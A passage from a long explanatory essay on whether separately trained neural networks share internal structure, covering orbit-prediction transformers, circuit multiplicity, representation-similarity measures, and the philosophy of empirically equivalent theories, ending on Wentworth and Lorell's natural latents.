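Theorems about exactly equal forecasts don't settle how much structure separately trained networks share in practice. Researchers have looked for shared structure by training networks further on new tasks, altering their weights, searching them for circuits and comparing their representations. They found that networks can produce the same behaviour through very different computations, although large networks tend to represent the same inputs as similar.

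### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitational force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns about the force. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. When predicting one step ahead, the transformer had a mean squared error about 6,000 times smaller than a forecast that repeats the last position. At a hundred steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

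They then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small amount of new data, to output the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 9,000 two-body systems. They also gave it two known forces from each of 1,000 test systems. A program then searched for a formula that fitted 1,000 of the network's other predictions for the test systems. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program instead returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, they applied the program to the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses,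 positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar known cases. The program recovered Newton's law all five times.

The five formulas all describe one fine-tuned network, and the samples were random draws from the same test data, so getting five formulas doesn't mean that the network contains five laws. More likely, no short formula fits the network's predictions well, so the search returns a different one for each sample.

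Another of their tests gives better evidence. They fine-tuned the network separately on 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples of a different linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These quantities determine the rest of an orbit, so a network that relied on them should treat states with similar values alike. The fine-tuned network often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

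Vafa and colleagues studied networks that were trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello and almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. Other fine-tuning tasks showed the same tendency. On a scale where 1 means a network fully distinguishes different boards, the transformer scored 0.63 for boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. It seems to group positions partly by what they allow next. This grouping is coarser than an epsilon-machine's, because two boards with the same legal moves now can lead to different games.

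### Changing the training changes the structure

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers. The network therefore had to learn that neighbouring bins are close in space. In the network they released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a blurred cloud.

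Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. So the same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, could represent either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how many past positions it could use. The version that used more positions also made better long-range forecasts, so a learner who chose between the two descriptions by forecasting accuracy would choose Kepler's.

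This result is a weaker reply to Vafa and colleagues than it first appears. The simulated sun always had the same mass and position, so the force depended only on where the planet was. For short time steps, the next position is roughly twice the current position minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. The force is therefore almost bound to be recoverable from a network that predicts well from two positions. A successful probe also does not show that the network would use the force when fine-tuned on a new task. Liu and colleagues suspect that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

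Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to the original test. They fine-tuned several orbit transformers on 25 known forces per orbit and checked the predicted force directions at 424 other positions. They scored each prediction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.337. A version that used positions relative to the star, with an extra training task about how its representation of each body changes over time, averaged 0.544. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the averages fell to 0.271 and 0.413.

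These figures come from one pretrained network of each kind, and 0.544 is still far from Newton's law. But another version, which computed how pairs of bodies move relative to each other, predicted future positions with less than half the squared error of the network that learned force directions best.

Other training methods recover other regularities. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a network trained on simulated positions and velocities had internal frequencies inversely proportional to orbit size raised to the power 1.4991, close to the exponent of 1.5 in Kepler's law. Fitting the training data closely does not guarantee that a learned regularity will carry over to new cases. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), two video models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely than pretrained models, but failed on new poses and scenes that the pretrained models could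 handle.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The orbit networks differed somewhat in their forecasts, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks whose outputs are practically identical. The first set came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 variants in each generation. A small network produces each picture by computing the colour of every pixel from its coordinates, so the picture shows the network's entire output.

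The researchers took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple and rearranged each into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then started a network of the same layout with random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error. After 100,000 steps, the skull it produced looked the same as the original.

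Each neuron's activity across all pixels can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer, and later neurons build on it. In the trained network, the pictures show irregular patches for 12 layers, and only the final output is symmetric.

Altering single weights makes the difference clearer. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and usually breaks its symmetry. The researchers chose examples that showed both networks at their best, but also published the results for all the weights.

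A simpler function shows how this can happen. Suppose one network computes k · (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)) and another computes a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x), where k, a and b all equal 1. Both networks return the absolute value of x. Changing k to 0.25 makes both sides of the graph less steep, while changing a to 0.25 affects only the right side. Changing a weight intervenes on the network's own mechanism, so it can distinguish networks that agree on every possible input.

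Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network's structure looked disorganised only because they had examined individual neurons. If so, rotating the axes might remove the tangle, as it does for size and elongation. They examined the directions in which the neurons' activity varied most, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The contrast remained, but the evidence is mainly visual and covers only three pictures.

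Lehman and Stanley (2026) measured this contrast in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained each skull network to open the mouth gradually and then close it, using only the part of the picture around the mouth. After each of 30 cycles, they measured the error in the rest of the picture. The evolved network kept the face intact, while the face drawn by the gradient-trained network steadily degraded. Two networks with the same outputs can therefore behave differently after the same further training.

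The open-mouthed pictures came from the evolved network itself, which could have given it an advantage. But it also forgot less when new pictures with an open mouth or a smaller nose were made in an image-editing program, although not every picture worked equally well. When the new target was an X painted across one side of the skull, both networks forgot a great deal. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks also made them forget more, even though their pictures looked the same at the start.

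*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra training objective intended to produce well-organised networks by gradient descent. Even if all learners preferred such networks, they might still disagree, because several well-organised structures usually fit the same data, as Lehman and Stanley point out. Between −1 and 1, for example, the absolute-value function is also one section of a repeating triangular wave. A network organised around the wave could easily change its frequency, while one organised around the V shape could easily change its slope. The two networks are equally well organised, but they give different outputs for every input beyond 1.

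### Many circuits in one small network

Comparing the mechanisms of two networks is harder if even a single network has more than one explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by finding the algorithm it runs and the neurons that implement it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many such explanations pass the field's usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

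Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answer when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

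Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite order, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its steps. For example, one algorithm for exclusive or checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. To test a match, a researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites the chosen neurons with the values they have for another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

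So even a test based on interventions did not narrow the possible explanations to one. The test checks only the effects of changing the internal variables that each explanation specifies, so two explanations that place the same logical step in different neurons can both pass.

Not all of these explanations meaningfully conflict. A network with two working copies of a circuit contains both, and many of the 85 circuits may overlap. A circuit can also work in isolation even if the full network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because rejecting a completely different one for having one extra neuron seems arbitrary.

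The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the two hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting with an algorithm from 8 to about 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. Large models are much wider and trained on many more tasks, so these trends don't indicate how many explanations a large model would have.

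The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain a working circuit, the complete network has at least that many.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Other research suggests that networks become more alike as they improve. In 2024 Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that the representations of larger networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. They reported that similarity increased with scale even between networks trained on images and those trained on text. This evidence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

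One way researchers compare two networks' representations is to measure the overlap between nearest neighbours. They give both networks the same n items, for instance by showing pictures to one and the matching captions to the other. For each item, they list the k other items whose representations are closest to its own in each network. The score is the share of the k items that appear in both lists, averaged over all n items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average.

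Suppose two networks represent six items by single numbers:

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Oak | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

With k = 1, the score is a perfect 1, because each item's nearest neighbour is its partner in both networks. Unrelated networks would average 0.2. Yet the first network places animals closer to vehicles than to trees, and the second does the opposite. With k = 2, the two lists for each item share only one of their two neighbours, so the score falls to 0.5, while the chance level rises to 0.4.

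The score does not depend on the distances themselves, so moving the trees in the first network from 30 and 31 to 3,000 and 3,001 would change neither result. It also does not depend on how a network computes its representations, so networks with entirely different circuits can get a perfect score.

The score can also be low for networks that make identical predictions. With k = 1, text P has a different nearest neighbour in the original and sheared models from the earlier example, so they score only 2/3, compared with 1/2 expected by chance.

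### Correcting the similarity scores

Many other similarity measures are global: they compare the arrangement of all the items at once. Gröger and colleagues show that chance agreement is a more serious problem for these measures. Even for unrelated networks, the score rises as the number of entries in each representation grows relative to the number of items. Wider networks can therefore seem more alike than narrower ones when they are not.

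Deeper networks have a similar advantage. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks require 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks require 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network, so that a picture of a cat might be paired with a caption about a bus. They repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers, many times on shuffled data, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling usually produced. After this correction, global similarity largely stopped growing with network size. Neighbour overlap between image and text networks remained significant, but agreement on the distances between neighbours did not.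 They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to one another, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) suggests that some global agreement survives correction. It examines 204 pairs of models and requires the two models' similarity values for the same items to match within a chosen tolerance. Global agreement was statistically significant for 196 pairs with a tolerance of 0.001 and for 123 pairs with a tolerance of 0.0001. Statistically significant agreement can be small, however, and both local and global agreement weakened as the tolerance became stricter.

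In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent texts, from one model's system into another's. Their method had no examples of the same text embedded by both models. The translations still pointed in nearly the same direction as the second model's own embeddings of the same texts, even when the models differed in architecture, size and training data. They were also accurate enough to reveal sensitive information about the original documents.

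A flexible translator can learn from matched pairs how the two systems correspond, but without pairs it has only the overall shape of each collection of embeddings to work from. Translation without pairs could not work for the independent Gaussian variables in the rectangle example, because their distribution looks the same after any rotation. The successful translations therefore suggest that the text models' embeddings have distinctive shapes in common, which is stronger agreement than shared neighbours alone. This result concerns only the embeddings, not the computations that produce them.

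### What this implies for today's models

The clearest evidence that networks can predict alike but use different mechanisms comes from small networks, because researchers can know the true structure or check every circuit. Comparable evidence about large language models is limited.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. The prompt described the orbit but did not say that the numbers to be filled in were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were not Newton's. Since these models could state Newton's law if asked, they may have failed to recognise that it applied. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the result may no longer hold.

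More accurate answers would not reveal a network's internal structure, just as getting every pixel right did not reveal the structure of the gradient-trained skull network. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but always failed with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Its successor, GPT-4, was right whatever the objects were. GPT-4 may have learned one general method of addition, or enough separate methods to cover every case tried.

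If two current models give similar answers, they probably also agree considerably about which inputs are similar. They are much less certain to use the same mechanisms or to change in the same way with further training. Ordinary training produced such hidden differences in the small networks, but nobody has measured how common they are in the largest models.

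## Scientific theories with the same observable consequences

Long before anyone compared neural networks, philosophers of science asked whether theories that make the same predictions must also give the same explanations. They call this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. It is often temporary, because new data will rule out some of the theories that fit the data collected so far. It would be permanent if conflicting theories fitted every observation anyone could ever make.

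### Rivals and rewordings

W. V. Quine discussed permanent underdetermination in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975). His thesis was that even a theory of the whole world would have conflicting rivals that imply exactly the same observations.

Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics textbooks would produce sentences that contradict the originals, such as "Every molecule has the same negative charge." Both versions would still make the same predictions, because neither word appears in reports of observations. Quine accepted the common-sense view that the two versions express one theory in different words.

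Quine separated real rivals from rewordings by asking whether one can turn the first theory into the second by replacing each of its predicates with an expression from the second. He called this "reconstrual of predicates". In the example, swapping the two words is enough. Johannesson (2022) recounts in *Quine’s Underdetermination Thesis* that Quine left open whether every theory of the world has a rival that no such replacement can reconcile with it. Quine did give a reason to expect rivals. A finite theory that implies infinitely many observations usually has to imply some unobservable matters too, which he called "stuffing", and theorists have some freedom in choosing it.

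### Newton's universe at rest or in motion

Isaac Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1980 that Newton's theory makes the same predictions if everything drifts through space at a constant velocity.

Adding a constant velocity u to every body changes each body's position at time t from x(t) to x(t) + ut. The distance between any two bodies stays the same, because both positions shift by ut. Each body's acceleration also stays the same, because u is constant. Newton's laws relate accelerations to forces, and gravitational forces depend only on masses and distances, so the laws still hold. One physicist may think that two trains move through space at 30 and 20 metres per second, and another may think that they move at 130 and 120, but both expect the distance between the trains to change by 10 metres every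 second.

The two physicists agree about all masses, forces, distances and relative velocities, and disagree only about absolute velocity. Within Newtonian mechanics, their accounts have exactly the same observable consequences. Interventions cannot distinguish them either, since pushing a train changes its velocity by the same amount on both accounts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the natural response of making no claim about absolute velocity. A physicist who does this can still make all the same predictions. Even if the universe is drifting, most of what Newton believed about it remains true.

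### Gravity as a force and as curved spacetime

In standard Newtonian theory, matter produces a gravitational potential, and the slope of the potential pulls bodies away from the straight paths they would otherwise follow. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs showed how to do without this force. In their version, called Newton–Cartan theory, matter curves spacetime, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths available. In the standard theory, a dropped ball accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. In Newton–Cartan theory, the ball moves freely, and the ground accelerates towards it because the rock underneath pushes the ground up.

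In *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, Weatherall (2014) uses two theorems by Andrzej Trautman to show how the theories match. For every model of the standard theory, exactly one curved spacetime has the same distribution of mass and the same paths for freely falling bodies. Every curved spacetime that meets two extra conditions on its curvature also matches some model of the standard theory. The equivalence is exact, but only for spacetimes that meet these conditions, and only if we treat just masses and paths as observable.

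Several standard models can match the same curved spacetime. Suppose matter of density ρ fills an infinite universe evenly. In units where the gravitational constant is 1, the potential φ must satisfy ∇²φ = 4πρ. One solution is

φ = (2π/3)ρr²,

where r is the distance from some chosen centre. Everything then falls towards this centre with an acceleration of (4π/3)ρr. But the universe is the same everywhere, so any other point could be the centre. A body that is 3 units from one possible centre and 1 unit from another feels three times as much force if the first is the real one.

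Nobody could detect the difference between one choice of centre and another, because two bodies a distance d apart accelerate towards each other at (4π/3)ρd wherever the centre is. The choice affects only the forces and which motions count as unaccelerated, and these effects cancel. Newton–Cartan theory, the geometrized version of Newtonian gravity, has no centre to choose, and *Classical General Relativity* notes that this resolves an old puzzle about infinite, uniform universes.

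### Quantum mechanics with and without definite positions

Quantum mechanics calculates probabilities from a wave function. Suppose a particle's wave function splits into two parts, one heading toward a left detector and the other toward a right detector, and the theory gives a probability of 0.64 that the left detector registers the particle. In the textbook version, the particle has no definite position until a detector registers it, and the wave function then collapses to one part.

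David Bohm's theory of 1952 has no collapse. The particle always has a definite position, and the wave function guides it to one of the two detectors. The rest of the wave function continues without a particle. Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory of 1957 also has no collapse, but it doesn't add particle positions to the wave function. Both detectors register the particle, each in its own branch of the world with its own copy of the observer.

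Bohm's theory and many-worlds share the wave function and the equation that governs it. Bohm's theory adds definite particle positions, whereas many-worlds has several equally real outcomes. Deleting the positions translates Bohm's complete description into the many-worlds description, but there is no translation back, because nobody could calculate the positions from the wave function alone.

Both theories give the left detector a probability of 0.64, but only under certain conditions. In Bohm's theory, the particles' starting positions must follow the distribution that the wave function prescribes. Otherwise, measured frequencies could differ from the usual predictions. When the positions do follow that distribution, observers can't know or set a position precisely enough to reveal the theory's extra structure. Defenders of many-worlds have to explain why an observer should assign 0.64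 to one outcome when both occur, and physicists and philosophers still dispute their explanations.

Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, adds that proofs of equivalence between Bohm's theory and textbook quantum mechanics have to treat every measurement as a measurement of position. Those proofs therefore depend on assumptions about which measuring instruments are possible.

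The match with the textbook version is not perfect either. Norton (2003) explains in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* that the uncollapsed part of the wave function has a tiny chance of producing a visible effect. Bohm compared this to the chance of a kettle freezing on a fire. Norton points out that people could once have said the same about any test between ordinary thermodynamics and the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, yet physicists eventually found practical tests. However, a test for collapse would not separate Bohm's theory from many-worlds, since neither theory includes collapse.

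### Three formal tests on two marbles

In 1970 Clark Glymour proposed definitional equivalence as a precise test of whether two theories are the same. To apply it, we extend each theory with definitions of the other's terms. The theories are equivalent if the extended versions have the same logical consequences.

Suppose the world contains only two marbles. According to one theory, exactly one marble is charged, and according to another, exactly one is neutral. The theories are definitionally equivalent because, if the first theorist defines "neutral" as "not charged" and the second defines "charged" as "not neutral", both theories imply that one marble is charged and the other is neutral.

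Without the charge, one theorist counts two objects, and another counts the pair that the marbles form as a third. The theories are not definitionally equivalent, as Glymour's test requires, because a definition can add words but not objects. Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson proposed a looser test, Morita equivalence, that also lets theorists build new kinds of object from old ones. If the marbles are a and b, the first theorist can form the combinations aa, ab, ba and bb, and then treat ab and ba as the same. This leaves three objects, with aa and bb standing for the marbles and ab for the pair. The second theorist can recover the original two by ignoring the pair. *Morita Equivalence* (2015) shows that theories that pass Glymour's test always pass this one, but some theories that pass this one fail Glymour's.

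Halvorson and Weatherall proposed a third test for physical theories, categorical equivalence, which does not use definitions. It compares each theory's models, which are the situations the theory allows, and the structure-preserving maps between those models. Two theories pass if their models and maps can be matched without losing any structure. The match has to be unique only up to isomorphism, so models with the same structure count as the same. Weatherall also requires the match to preserve observable content.

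There are two ways to map a model of two plain marbles onto itself, leaving the marbles alone or swapping them. Counting the pair as a third object doesn't change this, because swapping the marbles leaves the pair where it is, so the theories with and without the pair pass the test. If exactly one marble has a hidden charge, the swap no longer preserves the structure. Only one map remains, so the theory with the charge is not equivalent to the theory of plain marbles. But if a theorist decides that it makes no physical difference which marble is charged, the swap is permitted again and the two theories are equivalent.

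*Testing definitional equivalence of theories via automorphism groups* (Andréka, Madarász and Németi, 2022) describes definitional equivalence as the strictest of the three tests and categorical equivalence as the loosest.

None of the purely formal tests depends on what the words mean, which was Lawrence Sklar's objection to Glymour. Weatherall illustrates the problem with the mathematics of random motion, which applies both to a grain of pollen in a fluid and to prices on a stock market. Replacing "position" with "price" translates one theory into the other, but the theories are about different things. A translation therefore has to match each observable in one theory with the right observable in the other before a formal test can show that the theories agree about the rest.

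### Why the verdict on gravity depends on the test

Glymour concluded that standard Newtonian gravity and Newton–Cartan theory are not equivalent. Many potentials match the same curved spacetime, so the spacetime does not determine a single potential.

Weatherall replies that the same argument would split electromagnetism into two theories. Physicists can describe an electromagnetic field directly or through a vector potential, and many vector potentials correspond to the same field. They use the two descriptions interchangeably because they regard these potentials as representing the same physical situation. Differences of this kind are called gauge differences. If differences between gravitational potentials are also gauge, the two theories of gravity are categorically equivalent:

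| View of potentials that give the same motions | Equivalent to Newton–Cartan theory if models must match one to one? | Equivalent if physically identical models count as one? |
|---|---|---|
| They represent different situations | No | No |
| They represent the same situation | No | Yes |

The formal test does not settle which of these views is right, just as it did not settle whether it matters which marble is charged. Someone has to choose a view before applying the test. Weatherall leans towards treating the potentials as gauge, partly because treating them as different leads to contradictions in uniform universes like the one above.

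Weatherall notes that the theories are equivalent on either view, and by either standard of matching, if all matter lies in a finite region and the gravitational field fades to zero far away. Those conditions remove the freedom to choose a different potential. The disagreement is therefore partly about which universes the theory should cover.

Classical mechanics has a similar dispute. For a ball of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, Lagrangian mechanics uses position x and velocity v, and derives the motion from the difference between kinetic and potential energy, ½mv² − ½kx². Hamiltonian mechanics uses position and momentum p, and derives the motion from the sum of the two energies, p²/2m + ½kx². Both give an acceleration of −kx/m, and the equation p = mv translates between them.

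Physicists usually treat Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics as one theory, but Jill North argued in 2009 that Hamiltonian mechanics has less structure than Lagrangian mechanics. In *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, Curiel (2011) agrees that their geometrical structures differ, but argues that the Lagrangian framework is more natural for classical systems. As *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics* explains, Barrett later showed that whether the theories are equivalent depends on how one defines each theory's structure. Some definitions make them inequivalent, while another natural definition makes them categorically equivalent.

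*Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018) suggests that categorical equivalence may be necessary but not sufficient for two theories to be the same. It points out that proofs of categorical equivalence rely on deeper mathematical facts, such as Trautman's theorems or the general rule for converting velocities into momenta.

### An answer to Quine's question

Johannesson used a formal test to settle Quine's question for a large class of theories. The proof starts with a theory that includes infinitely many unobservable objects, such as numbers. The rival theory is at first only a rewording, in which numbers do not exist and the same claims apply to objects called "numbers*".

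The rival then gains another set of objects, "numbers**", which obey the laws of arithmetic, and the claim that none of them encodes a proof of a contradiction in the theory as it stood before this claim. No translation can turn every consequence of the enlarged rival into a consequence of the original theory, even if the translation ignores some of the objects. This follows from a result that Solomon Feferman derived from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Yet the additions imply nothing new about observables, because any infinite collection of objects can contain a copy of the numbers.

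The proof covers every consistent theory of this kind whose axioms follow a rule that a computer could check. Johannesson expects any straightforward logical formulation of general relativity to qualify, because it would include infinitely many real numbers.

An obvious objection is that the rival theory doesn't need numbers**, and that anyone could delete the claims about them. Johannesson replies that one can rewrite the rival so that all its other claims hold only if the claims about numbers** do. Deleting those claims would then make the rest of the theory useless. This answers Quine's logical question, but it should not worry a physicist much, since the rival can agree with the original about every particle and force.

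### Equivalence when other assumptions change

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that any judgement that two theories are observationally equivalent is provisional. A theory makes predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, such as how an instrument works or how many planets there are. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, added an eighth planet to their assumptions and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which did not exist. Since scientists revise their assumptions and invent new instruments, theories that now make the same predictions may later make different ones.

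Absolute velocity once seemed to be such a case. If light travels at a fixed speed through absolute space, its measured speed should depend on how fast the observer is moving. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect in 1887 and did not find it.

The physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the idea of absolute rest by assuming that moving rods shrink and moving clocks slow down. With suitable adjustments, his theory makes the same predictions about rods and clocks as Albert Einstein's special relativity. Changes to the auxiliary assumptions first threatened this equivalence and then restored it.

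Defenders of underdetermination can also reply by comparing whole systems of belief, including all auxiliary assumptions. Or they can grant that two particular theories may stop being equivalent, but argue that a theory is still underdetermined if it always has some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes over time.

Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with the same observable consequences can have different amounts of support. A successful prediction does not always support a theory. For example, the hypothesis that reading scripture causes puberty in boys implies that a boy who reads scripture will reach puberty, but everyone expects that anyway. A theory may also gain support from a broader, well-confirmed theory that implies it but not the other.

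Norton gives the example of a world created in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. Geologists can use the fossils to date the eras of an ancient Earth, but the fossils are no evidence for a creation in 4004 BC rather than 8008 BC. Someone who believes in the recent creation has to use the ancient history to work out which fossils to expect, and then deny that that history happened.

Norton acknowledges, however, that for a Bayesian only the prior can favour one of two hypotheses with the same observational consequences. The geologist's preference may be reasonable, but data cannot change the mind of a learner who starts with the opposite preference.

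### Equivalences that are easy to prove

Norton's main objection is that examples of theories with the same observable consequences are poor evidence that every theory has a real rival. Proving that two theories share these consequences requires a manageable description of them, which will usually rely on each theory's central concepts. A short proof must then relate the concepts of one theory to those of the other, so the theories probably have similar structures. If one has extra structure, the predictions don't need it, since the other theory makes them without it. Any two theories that can be proved observationally equivalent within a journal article may therefore be versions of one theory.

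Absolute velocity fits this argument well because no prediction depends on it. The flat background that standard Newtonian gravity adds to Newton–Cartan theory also fits, and Norton reports that most physicists now regard it as superfluous.

Bohm's theory is harder to judge. Norton describes, without endorsing, an argument that a supporter of the textbook version can make: Bohm takes the position found by a measurement and projects it back in time for no reason. But Weatherall notes that many philosophers of physics consider the textbook theory incoherent and Bohm's theory coherent. If they are right, the positions help make the theory coherent even though they add no predictions. Supporters of many-worlds can also call the positions superfluous, and a Bohmian can reply that without them nothing singles out the one outcome we see.

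The earlier example of the coin and the urn shows another limit of Norton's argument. Their equivalence is easy to prove, but it ends once someone forces a result. The argument is therefore reliable only if "observable consequences" include the results of everything that observers could do.

Magnus and Frost-Arnold (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, conclude that no rule determines when apparent rivals are really one theory. In actual scientific cases, merging them usually means treating something that one theory seems to posit as only a figure of speech or a calculating device. Nobody can now detect that thing, so there is no reliable way to tell whether to keep it.

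### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford accepts that there is no convincing general proof that scientific theories have observationally equivalent rivals. But a rival only has to fit the evidence available today to cast doubt on a theory, and it may do so even if no one has thought of it yet.

Stanford's evidence is historical. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to modern theories. At each stage, the available evidence also supported the next theory, which nobody had yet conceived. The planetary orbits known in 1700, for instance, fitted both Newton's theory and general relativity, which Einstein did not publish until 1915. Stanford argues that this has happened so often, and in so many fields, that today's best theories probably have rivals that nobody has conceived.

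Unlike the pairs above, these rivals make different predictions, which future evidence can test. But someone must propose a rival before anyone can test it, and even two learners whose opinions have merged may have missed the same one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Philip Kitcher's reply to worries about merely possible rival theories: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Most philosophers of science agree that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to give up a successful theory. They also note that the convincing examples of equivalent theories all come from highly mathematical physics, so we may learn little from them about biology or geology.

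In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén responds more directly to Stanford's historical argument. Dellsén argues that failing to find rivals to a theory is evidence that there are none, and that the strength of this evidence depends on how scientific communities work and how long they have had to look. If so, Stanford's record of past failures does not count equally against every theory. A theory that large, competitive groups have tried to replace for a century is less likely to have an undiscovered rival than one that a small group proposed last year.

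### A limited precedent for AI models

Wentworth and Lorell connect this history to AI by asking when the concepts of one mind or theory carry over to another. Their scientific example is general relativity, which reduces to Newtonian gravity in suitable conditions and so preserves much of the earlier theory. Although they take Quine's problem seriously, they think minds in the same environment largely converge on the same concepts in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already worked out what the words were likely to mean. They also cite engineers' success in merging separately trained networks. This evidence suggests that permanent disagreement is not the usual outcome, but it does not guarantee agreement in any particular case.

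Vafa and colleagues modeled their orbit experiment on the step from Kepler to Newton, but those two theories are not observationally equivalent. Newton's law also predicts how planets disturb one another's orbits, which Kepler's perfect ellipses leave out. The historical case is therefore a precedent for a network that forecasts well within a limited range without finding the broader law, but not for two complete world models that no observation could distinguish.

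## Two agents translating each other's latent variables

Babies, scientists and trained networks often arrive at similar concepts, but a particular pair of learners may not. Wentworth and Lorell consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observables but may explain them with different latent variables and may disagree about everything else. They prove a theorem that identifies which latent variables Alice can be sure of finding in Bob's model, whatever that model is.

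### Mediation and redundancy

Each agent's latent variable has to explain why the two observables are correlated. A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent once we know its value. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a field of tulips and sunflowers, where the observables are a plant's height and flower colour. The sunflowers are yellow and over 1.5 metres tall, and the tulips are red and under 1 metre. Colour predicts height across the whole field but not within either species, so species mediates between colour and height.

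A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it. Anyone who knows either the height or the colour of a plant in this field knows its species, so the species is redundant too. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a natural latent.

| Latent | Makes height and colour independent? | Recoverable from either one alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Yes | Yes |
| Exact height | Yes | No, colour does not reveal it |
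| A constant | No | Yes |

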